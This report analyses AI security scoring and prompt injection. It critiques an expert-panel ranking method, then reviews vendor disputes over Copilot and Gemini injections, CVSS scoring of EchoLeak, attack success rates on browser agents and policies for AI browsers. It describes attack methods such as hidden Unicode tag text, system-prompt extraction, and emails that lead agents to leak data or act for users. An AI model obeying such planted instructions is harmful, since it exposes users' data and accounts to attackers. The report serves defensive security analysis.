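They based these values on the description of each rating in the scoring guide that participants had in front of them. On the converted scale, a 5 counts as much as ten 4s or a hundred 3s. A project with one 5 and nine 2s has the same average as a project with ten 4s.

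The conversion can reverse the order of two projects. Suppose ten people rate both. The first project gets seven 4s and three 5s, which average 4.3 and convert to (7 × 10 + 3 × 100) ÷ 10 = 37. The second gets five 3s and five 5s, which average only 4.0 but convert to (5 × 1 + 5 × 100) ÷ 10 = 50.5, so it ranks higher after the conversion.

This happened in the real data. The agenda doesn't list individual ratings, but its averages and standard deviations make it possible to work them out:

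| Project | 5s | 4s | 3s | 2s | 1s | Plain average | Converted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.36 | 42.73 |
| Resource hub | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 | 8.75 |

If projects were ranked by their average rating, confidential computing and five other projects in the importance top ten would rank above the deterrence strategy, leaving it in seventh place at best. The same reconstruction for the whole top ten shows that the projects are ordered by the share of raters who gave them a 5, and that lower ratings only break ties.

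With so few raters, one person's rating can change a project's rank substantially. If one of the four people who gave deterrence a 5 had given it a 4, its importance would have been 36.9 and it would have ranked seventh. One person's 5 contributed 100 of the hub's 105 importance points. If that person had given it a 4, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have been about 0.33 instead of 2.29, and it would have dropped out of the top ten.

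Plain averages would still have put the hub first. With the same denominators, its cost-effectiveness would be 2.75 ÷ 3.8 = 0.72, and none of the other 19 published projects could exceed 0.43 even if every rater had given it a 5. The hub costs so little that another project could outrank it only if importance scores varied much more, as they can on the steep scale.

### When a steep scale makes sense

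On a 1-to-5 scale, the most important project can count for only five times as much as the least important. That is a serious distortion if a few projects matter far more than the rest, as seems to be true in several other fields. *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, collects datasets on health, education, climate and social policy. In one, covering about 100 health measures for developing countries, the top 2.5% prevented around 50 times as much illness per dollar as the median.

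Such datasets tend to exaggerate the differences, partly because an error in a measure's favor can make it look outstanding. After allowing for this, 80,000 Hours estimates that the best measurable options in a field are usually 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the average one, and that the spread is wider when options that nobody can measure in advance are included. The data don't concern security, and they combine importance with cost, but they support a scale steeper than 1 to 5. They also give reason for caution about scores of 100, since an expert's opinion of a project that doesn't exist yet is weaker evidence than a health study.

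The converted values may also not match what the raters meant. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, studied how people use rating scales, mainly for questions about wellbeing. They measure how uneven a scale is by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring values by the largest standard deviation possible. The result is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap covers the whole scale. The agenda's gaps are 10, 1, 9 and 90, which gives 0.76. In their experiments, most people's gaps were close to equal, and very uneven ones were rare.

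Normally, someone who gives a 5 instead of a 4 probably doesn't mean "ten times as important". The agenda's raters may have meant it, because their guide apparently described the ratings in roughly those terms. But they had 68 projects to rate, and people rating quickly may well fall back on treating 5 as slightly better than 4.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated more than 40,000 published results with different gaps between scale points. The direction of an effect usually stayed the same, but the relative size of two effects often changed considerably. A ranking of projects that all have positive scores depends on relative size, so it could easily change too. Medians avoid this problem because the middle rating stays in the middle however the scale is spaced. But with 68 projects and only five possible ratings, medians would leave many projects tied. The deterrence strategy and confidential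 computing, for example, both have a median of 4.

### Projects that divide the panel

The agenda measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the original ratings, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. Across the 68 projects, the standard deviation ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 and averaged 0.89. Confidential computing had one of the lowest, 0.52, because everyone who rated it gave it a 4 or a 5. Deterrence had a standard deviation of 1.12, with ratings from 2 to 5.

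On the converted scale this difference almost disappears. The standard deviations are 43 for confidential computing and 48 for deterrence, since nearly all the variation comes from whether a rater gave a 5 or something else. Gekker and colleagues recognised this, so they calculated disagreement on the original scale. Their main ranking tables show disagreement as shades from white to red, and the numbers are in an appendix.

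They don't report why people disagreed about deterrence, but their discussion of the project includes reasons for both high and low ratings. Another country might now expect few consequences for stealing an American company's model weights, and a declared policy of sanctions could change that. But declaring AI systems a strategic asset could advertise how valuable and vulnerable they are, and rigid public commitments could lead to escalation. The disagreement may partly reflect differences in risk tolerance, so more evidence might not resolve it.

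The conversion favours divisive projects because a 5 adds much more than a 2 or 3 takes away. Some evidence suggests that experts would want to favour such projects to a degree. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) showed experienced biomedical researchers summaries of real grant proposals with invented reviewers' scores, and asked which ones they would fund. The US National Institutes of Health, the main funder in their field, ranks proposals by average score, but the researchers would accept an average 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, for each extra point of variance (the square of the standard deviation). Those who knew a proposal's subject best liked disagreement most. A possible reason is that radical ideas tend to split reviewers, while safe ones get good marks from everybody.

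The agenda's conversion gives more weight to variance than these researchers did. Their trade-off is equivalent to 0.2 points of average per point of variance on a five-point scale. In the invented example, a panel that gave only 4s and 5s would need an average of 4.45 to match the divided panel's converted score of 50.5. The divided panel's average was 0.45 points lower, at 4.0, and its variance was about 0.75 points higher. The conversion therefore trades 0.6 points of average per point of variance, three times the researchers' rate.

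The projects researchers prefer to fund are not necessarily the ones that work. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, looked at 227 biomedical grants and found that better average scores were associated with more citations, but disagreement among reviewers was not. However, a proposal that one reviewer loved and the others disliked would rarely have won funding, so the data include few of the cases that a steep scale is meant to help.

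Even if it is wise to back divisive research, the same argument doesn't easily apply to a deterrence strategy. When a research grant fails, the funder usually loses little besides the money. A badly designed threat against another state could make things worse, and the people who gave it low ratings may know something important. The scoring allows for harmful projects by giving a 1 a negative value, but a single 4 is enough to cancel it. A panel could therefore rank a policy first even if several members thought it dangerous.

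### Commercial interests and a small panel

Some of the people who wrote the agenda could profit from it. Three of them, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, which sells audits, security assessments and red-teaming, where hired experts attack a system to test its defences. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own part of it. According to the disclosure statement, several recommendations, including auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications, could expand Irregular's market. Those two have the second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations about agents.

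RAND responded by having independent reviewers assess the paper. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they received the full disclosure before they started. RAND asked them whether the method could systematically favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

The results show little sign of bias. The projects ranked first are a government strategy and a free collection of resources, which would earn Irregular little, and the printed cost-effectiveness list omits the auditing protocols that would have helped its business. Still, reviewers can spot an unsupported recommendation more easily than they can judge a choice such as the steepness of a scale, because several options are defensible and each produces a different order.

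The size of the panel is probably a bigger problem than the conflicts of interest. Gekker and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and direct invitations, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the sample and that a few individuals' judgements could sway the scores. Only nine people rated the deterrence strategy. Even if they had been a random sample of experts, the standard error of its importance score would be about 16 points, and fewer than 12 points separate first place from tenth. A different panel of 14 experts could easily have ordered the top ten differently, and perhaps put some different projects in it.

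A larger panel would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't show whether the conversion reflects what the experts think. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a NIST study by Mell, Spring and colleagues, tested how well a different formula, the standard equation for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities, captures the opinions of the experts who maintain it. Irregular and RAND report no such test of their formula, but they could run one cheaply by showing the participants pairs of projects and asking which should come first. Including a pair like the one in the invented example would show whether the panel would put the project with five 3s and five 5s ahead.

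## Prompt injection reports that vendors decline to treat as vulnerabilities

When someone reports a prompt injection in an AI product, the vendor first decides whether it is a vulnerability. If so, the vendor usually fixes it and rates its severity, and may publish it under a CVE number. Otherwise, the vendor closes the case and the finding seldom reaches public databases, which may have contributed to OWASP's low count of prompt injections. Microsoft and Google have both closed reports this way since 2025. Neither seems to have disputed what the researcher made the product do, only whether it was a security flaw.

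### Four reports about Microsoft Copilot

TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection* describes four weaknesses in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that the security engineer John Russell published in January 2026. Russell used both direct and indirect prompt injection to get Copilot to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its operator. He also got around a ban on certain file types by uploading a file encoded as plain text, which could then be decoded, and he ran commands in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated Linux environment.

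Microsoft closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", as HackingPassion quotes it. It judged them by whether they crossed a security boundary, such as the one between two customers' files. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft found that they affected only the user's own session and gave nobody extra privileges or access to other people's data.

Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for AI flaws so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss them in the same terms. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click, the rating is Important. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. OWASP ranks leaks of hidden context eighth on its 2026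 list, but it too regards a leaked system prompt as dangerous mainly when the prompt contains secrets or enforces security rules.

Russell replied that he had tried the same methods on Anthropic's Claude, which refused all of them. This is good evidence against the claim that such behaviour is an unavoidable limitation of language models. It doesn't address Microsoft's point, because a trick that Claude blocks may still harm only the person who performs it.

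A better argument for Russell is that attackers combine small weaknesses. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, August 2026) reported that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs used one Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Russell's commands might never have led that far, and Microsoft could reasonably say that the escape is the vulnerability. But an attacker normally has to run something inside a sandbox before breaking out of it, so a vendor has reason to track such footholds even if it doesn't rate them.

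Microsoft did act on another Copilot report in January 2026. Varonis, a data security company, had found an attack called Reprompt, in which a single link could hijack a session in the personal version of Copilot and steal the user's data. Microsoft patched the flaw, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Unlike Russell's findings, Reprompt affected someone other than the attacker.

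### Invisible text in Gemini

The dispute over Google's assistant Gemini did involve a victim. It concerned ASCII smuggling, in which an attacker sends the model a message that the human reader can't see. The attacker writes the message in "tag" characters, which most programs don't display. These characters are part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character. Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported the technique to Google on September 18, 2025, and went public after Google said it would take no action, according to Cybersecurity News.

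In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni's most worrying demonstration used a calendar invitation that looked normal but contained hidden text. When Gemini read the event, it took in a false organiser, a false description and a link chosen by the attacker. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation first.

Google answered that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it deceives a person rather than breaking into a system. It added that acting on the report "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. This argument has some merit, because anyone can already send an invitation with a visible lie about who is organising the meeting, and an attacker who can't use invisible characters has many other ways to lie. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales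 also use these characters, so a filter can't simply delete them all.

But people can't examine hidden text as they could a visible lie, and they get the result from an assistant they trust. BGR reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek didn't, so a defence was evidently feasible. Google's second reason is the weaker one, because a filter would stop one kind of deception from reaching users even though it wouldn't make them any harder to fool.

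Google does defend against some hidden-text attacks. Some coverage of the dispute, including TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, describes a different trick that uses white text on a white background. Google had already published mitigations for similar attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation reveals Google Gemini for Workspace flaw*. Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you solve and then move on from, which is a sensible reason to prefer layers of defence to a patch for each trick. Even so, FireTail's *Peek a boo emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reported in January that instructions hidden in an emoji still worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not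 on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant.

### Should a report have to show concrete harm?

Vendors have practical reasons for a strict criterion. Google's bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It initially excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its maker has forbidden. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, that staff can't easily tell a new one from a duplicate, and that there may be infinitely many. The last two reasons also apply to prompt injection. If every rewording of a malicious instruction earned a reward, researchers could send thousands, and each fix might block only one wording.

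GitHub, which Microsoft owns, pays researchers nothing for showing that a stranger's text can influence its coding assistant's output. They have to demonstrate a concrete consequence, such as access to another customer's code or an action that skips a required confirmation. This puts the burden of proof on the people who know the attack best, and it filters out exaggeration. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but describes one by Zenity as sobering. Zenity's researchers had copied the kind of customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built, emailed the copy, and received customer data in reply.

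Both sides have commercial interests. FireTail and Zenity sell protection for AI systems, so they benefit from alarming findings. Vendors save money and avoid embarrassment by accepting fewer findings as vulnerabilities.

The criterion works less well when the consequences depend on how customers use the product. An injection that only changes a summary may be harmless today but serious next year, when the same assistant can pay invoices, and a vendor that closes the report has to remember to reopen it. The criterion also leaves out some losses. If an employee wires money to a fraudster because Gemini named the finance director as the organiser of a meeting, Google can call that social engineering because no software has exceeded its permissions, but the employee's company still loses the money. Companies that use these products should therefore not take a closed report as evidence that the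 attack is harmless to them.

### EchoLeak's two severity scores

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, clearly met Microsoft's criterion. Researchers at Aim Security spent about three months reverse-engineering the assistant and found the flaw in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). An attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. Copilot read them, looked up unrelated internal data, and put it into a web request that the attacker could observe.

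*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Microsoft fixed the flaw, gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and reported no known exploitation. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (Critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which makes its own assessments, scored it 7.5 (High).

Microsoft and the NVD both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to score severity. The rater chooses a value for each of eight inputs, and a formula turns those values into a base score. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists Microsoft's choices, and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the NVD's.

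| Input | What the rater judges | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success needs conditions the attacker can't control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether a victim has to do something | None | None |
| Scope | Whether the harm extends beyond the flawed component's own area | Changed | Unchanged |
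| Confidentiality | Harm to secrecy | High | High |
| Integrity | Harm from unauthorised changes | Low | None |
| Availability | Harm from outages | None | None |
| **Base score** | | **9.3** | **7.5** |

Each choice has a fixed number. When the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

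base score = exploitability + impact, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

For the NVD's choices, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. High confidentiality harm counts as 0.56 and the other two harms as 0, so impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The total is 7.5. A changed scope alters the impact formula slightly and multiplies the sum by 1.08.

Changing only the scope would have raised the NVD's score to 8.6, and changing only integrity would have raised it to 8.2. Both changes are needed to pass 9.0, where the Critical rating begins. It is defensible to score the scope as changed, because the stolen data came from mail and files outside Copilot, or as unchanged, because Copilot already had permission to read them.

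The difference in scores had little practical effect in this case, because Microsoft runs the service and fixed the flaw centrally. If customers had needed to install a patch themselves, a company that patches Critical flaws first might have installed it weeks earlier under the higher score.

### Scoring a flaw that works only some of the time

CVSS has no input for how often an attack succeeds. The closest input is attack complexity, where "Low" means the attacker can expect repeatable success. A language model may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, for example, describes an injection, rated Medium, that didn't work on every attempt. If a rater treated this unreliability as high complexity, the NVD's score for EchoLeak would fall from 7.5 (High) to 5.9 (Medium).

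A high complexity rating would often be misleading, however, because attackers can easily try again. Suppose an injected email works 5% of the time and an attacker sends it to 100 employees. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. But a vendor who tests the same attack ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work, and may conclude in good faith that the report is wrong. The success rate can also change whenever the vendor updates the model.

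User interaction is also hard to score when an attack starts with someone asking an assistant to summarise the inbox. CVSS guidance counts merely visiting an infected web page as an interaction, so asking for a summary probably should count as well, although the victim has done nothing unusual. Counting it would lower a score of 7.5 to 6.5. The confidentiality and integrity ratings depend on what each customer has connected to the assistant. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

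CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, partly fixed this by replacing the scope metric with separate ratings for harm to other systems and by distinguishing passive from active user interaction. It still has no input for how often an attack succeeds.

### How consistently do people use CVSS?

Raters disagree about ordinary software flaws as well. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four of eight flaws. For each of the five flaws whose scope ratings they examined, about 60% of raters chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed", although the flaws were quite different. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people about scope, "you get 10 coin tosses". With a 60/40 split, two raters picked at random would disagree about 48% of the time, so it isn't surprising that Microsoft and the NVD disagreed.

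Raters also disagreed about user interaction. One of the flaws was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs for everyone who visits. In the official examples, this flaw requires user interaction, but only 58% of the raters chose that answer. Another participant described arbitrarily choosing an attack vector to force the score down to Low.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity category. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) had changed. Severity rose in 27 and fell in 24, so the raters were inconsistent rather than stricter or more lenient overall.

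These figures probably overstate the inconsistency for a typical flaw. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose cases that experts argue about, and kept some of the most disputed ones for the follow-up. Two of the four flaws in the follow-up were only missing precautions or small leaks of technical information, not really vulnerabilities. But several of the disputed cases are among the most common flaws in software, and a second opinion matters when experts disagree. Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better.

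Most participants still considered CVSS useful, and 59% used it to set priorities. FIRST, which maintains it, says that CVSS measures severity and not risk, unlike scores based on observed exploitation.

### What OWASP's AI scoring system adds

OWASP has started a project, the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* (AIVSS), to score AI flaws differently. The project is based on the view that CVSS is insufficient for AI, because attackers can manipulate a model with crafted inputs, and because a model's reasoning is hidden and can change after retraining or with a different prompt.

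Version 0.5 of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, released in 2025 for AI agents, keeps the CVSS base score and adds a second score out of 10 for the agent. To get the second score, the rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits, including autonomy, tool use, memory and non-determinism, and adds up the ratings. The formula averages the two scores and multiplies the result by a factor for known exploitation.

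OWASP's method makes the rater consider what an agent can do, which CVSS covers only indirectly. But it treats non-determinism as a trait of the agent rather than the success rate of a particular attack, so the rater still has nowhere to record that an injection works 5% of the time. Averaging the trait score with the CVSS score can also lower the result, even though OWASP meant to capture dangers that CVSS misses. If a rater gave Copilot 5 out of 10 for its traits, then before the adjustment for exploitation, Microsoft's score for EchoLeak would fall to 7.15 and the NVD's to 6.25, which would halve the gap between them.

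The gap would shrink only if both raters gave the agent the same total, and they could differ on any of the ten added judgements. It is unclear whether people agree more closely on AIVSS scores than on CVSS scores. OWASP could find out by repeating Wunder and colleagues' study with AI flaws, giving a few dozen practitioners the same descriptions, comparing their scores, and asking them to score the flaws again some months later.

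### Coarse categories can put the smaller risk first

Even when raters agree, categories such as "High" and "Medium" can put risks in the wrong order, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and impact categories. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%, and that it can give the higher priority to the smaller risk. The errors are worst when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, as is common in security. Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random.

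Suppose a company rates a yearly probability below 10% as Low and one from 10% to 50% as Medium. The company rates any loss from $100,000 to $1 million as Medium. Its matrix gives a Medium loss Medium priority if the probability is Medium, and Low priority if the probability is Low.

| Threat | Yearly probability | Loss | Priority | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant promises customers refunds they aren't owed | 11% (Medium) | $110,000 (Medium) | Medium | $12,100 |
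| Injected email makes the assistant leak customer data | 9% (Low) | $900,000 (Medium) | Low | $81,000 |

The company would deal with the refunds first, although the leak's expected loss is nearly seven times as large.

Microsoft's classification of prompt injections can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose one flaw needs no click but works on 1% of targets, and another always works once the victim clicks a link, which 20% of people do. If an attacker sends 1,000 emails for each, the first flaw produces 10 victims and the second 200. Judged only by the number of clicks needed, the first would be Critical and the second Important. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which could correct the order if its staff know the success rates. Attacks that need no click deserve special attention because training users to be careful can't prevent them, and they keep appearing.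 On December 5, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more such methods, together named ReLeak.

In the refund example, the priority in the matrix depended on whether the chance was 9% or 11%, which nobody can reliably tell, and an eightfold difference in the size of the loss had no effect on it. A company could avoid this mistake by keeping its rough estimates next to the labels.

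## AI browsers and agents: block, restrict or accept

Companies that let staff use AI browsers are exposed to prompt injection whether or not the vendor counts it as a vulnerability. An AI browser, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas or Perplexity's Comet, has a built-in assistant that can summarise pages and an agent that can click, type and fill in forms. The agent can work on sites where the employee is logged in, so it has the employee's permissions while it reads text that strangers wrote. Ordinary browsers keep the sites in different tabs apart, but Alex Lisle of Reality Defender, which makes deepfake detectors, points out in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* that an AI browser's assistant uses the data in all of them.

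Some security chiefs block AI browsers, some limit what the agent can do, and some accept the risk. Anyone who allows these browsers has to plan for attacks that get through.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that it is dangerous to assume prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack with a reliable fix. Many security professionals make this assumption.

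SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a website inserts the name a visitor types into an SQL command and returns the matching record. A visitor who adds a command of their own may get the whole database. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command.

Language models have no equivalent, because they receive instructions and data in one stream. Developers can label a web page as data or train the model to give less weight to instructions in it, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. Filters that look for known phrases fail because an attacker can reword the instruction.

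David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves. Programmers can normally fix this flaw, but he argues that they can't fix it in a language model, so organisations should treat prompt injection as a residual risk. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". His argument concerns current models and doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. It also leaves room for protection outside the model, since ordinary code can refuse to send an email even when an attacker has fooled the model.

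OpenAI came to a similar view of its own browser that month. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a model to attack the browser's agent by trial and error, with access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders don't get. In one attack the model found, an email told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and expects to keep doing this for years.

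### How often attacks succeeded in 2026

Some agents have since become much harder to fool. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes 129 browser scenarios, each giving an attacker ten attempts. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the earlier Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With "auto mode", which checks incoming pages for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions, none succeeded against Opus 5. But a newer or larger model isn't always safer. Without safeguards, 0.93% of attempts succeeded against the smaller Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5.

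The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the optimistic reading of the result, no failures in 129 scenarios, while noting that it depends on auto mode. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. They aren't a random sample, and a new attacker may try something that the testers didn't. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a commissioned test of auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool also found an attack success rate of zero, before one researcher got 60 to 80% on a small sample.

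Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected attacks from real websites for *BrowseSafe++*. Several of them work at Perplexity, which sells an AI browser. They selected 1.09 million candidates from the pages a deployed browser agent had read over about a year, and a panel of AI models judged that 58,036 contained an instruction meant to divert an agent. Most of the candidates already looked suspicious, so this is weak evidence of how common such pages are on the web as a whole. But it shows that a lack of attempts doesn't explain the shortage of recorded incidents behind OWASP's ranking dispute.

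Most of those attempts were weak. Chen and colleagues tried a sample of them on seven agents, then had other AI models rewrite each failed injection using feedback from the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of 1,024 tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns split the rewritten attacks into those that only had to change the agent's answer and those that had to make it take an action, such as altering a file.

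| Agent's model | As found | Rewritten | Rewritten: change an answer | Rewritten: cause an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

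The last column probably matters most to a company. Sonnet 5's 7.9% there is close to Anthropic's own result, in which at least one attack worked in 9 of 129 scenarios (7%), but the tests differ so much that this is only a rough check. Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom get so many tries, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and repeated attempts may give them away. However, an attacker can often test attacks on their own copy of the same product first.

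A separate detector helps, but it also raises false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at spotting injections in this study, flagged about 14 to 15% of harmless pages. For an employee whose agent reads 100 pages a day, that would mean about 14 false alarms daily. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained flagged between 1.35% and 7.4%. The harmless pages were copies of attacked pages with the injection removed, so ordinary pages might cause fewer alarms. Asking the agent itself to watch for attacks is less promising, because in 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, the same model had recognised it in a separate test.

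### The case for blocking

Gartner, a technology advisory firm, told its clients in December 2025 that "CISOs [chief information security officers] must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Prompt injection was only one of the reasons its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts gave. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, they also worried about confidential data going to the vendor's cloud, agents booking the wrong flights, and employees telling the browser to complete their security training.

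In the best-known advice to block, from Gartner, the end date depends on each company's risk tolerance. Gartner meant the block to last until companies can manage the risks adequately, and added that those "with low risk tolerance" may need to keep it for longer.

The main argument for waiting is that a company can unblock a browser next year but can't take back leaked data. Customers also have difficulty checking whether a browser is safe. Gartner suggested assessing the AI services behind it, but Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that vendors won't let customers audit how their models work.

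Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, reported in October that major US banks were restricting customers' agents from accessing their accounts. A bank gains little when a customer saves ten minutes, but may have to refund the money if the agent pays a fraudster, so it loses less by blocking agents than an employer would by blocking those its staff use.

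### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

David C recommends designing a system as if the attacker could directly use every tool the model can. He likes a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. The rule is strict, because an agent that reads the inbox couldn't also pay the invoices it finds there.

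Restricting agents allows more use than blocking them. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions and send out secrets. Meta's "rule of two" permits an agent only two of these properties in a session unless a person approves its actions. OpenAI's "logged-out mode", in which the agent browses without the user's accounts, removes most of the private data. Fortune (2025) also describes OpenAI's "Watch Mode", which helps keep the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites.

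Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, an OWASP contributor, considers these rules helpful but incomplete. He says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). This makes sense, since an agent that can't send anything out may still be able to delete files. Fogel adds that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands already on the list. He wants monitoring that can stop an agent within minutes, and login credentials that expire quickly.

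Steve Wilson, who co-led the OWASP list on which excessive agency rose this year, recommends similar controls. According to Constantin, he wants read-only tools, requests that stay within the user's permissions, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Limiting requests to the user's permissions does little to protect a finance director, whose permissions are what an attacker wants. Lionel Litty, security chief of the browser security company Menlo Security, would limit which sites an AI browser can reach, control what data may leave and scan its downloads.

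Many companies seem to be moving in this direction. Townsend (2026) reported in September, in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, that security chiefs were adding guardrails against agents with too many privileges.

### Accepting the risk, on purpose or by default

Opponents of a ban doubt that it would work. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls it futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that "blanket bans are rarely sustainable long-term strategies". He wants companies to assess each AI service and adopt it in a measured way that fits their risk appetite. He therefore accepts some risk, but not unrestricted agents.

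Randolph Barr, security chief of Cequence Security, welcomes warnings like Gartner's but told TechNewsWorld that people get around them. Employees try new tools at home, then bring the habit to work through personal devices and synchronised browser settings. Security teams can't monitor agents they don't know about, and *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT* (Cawley, 2026) suggests that this situation is already normal.

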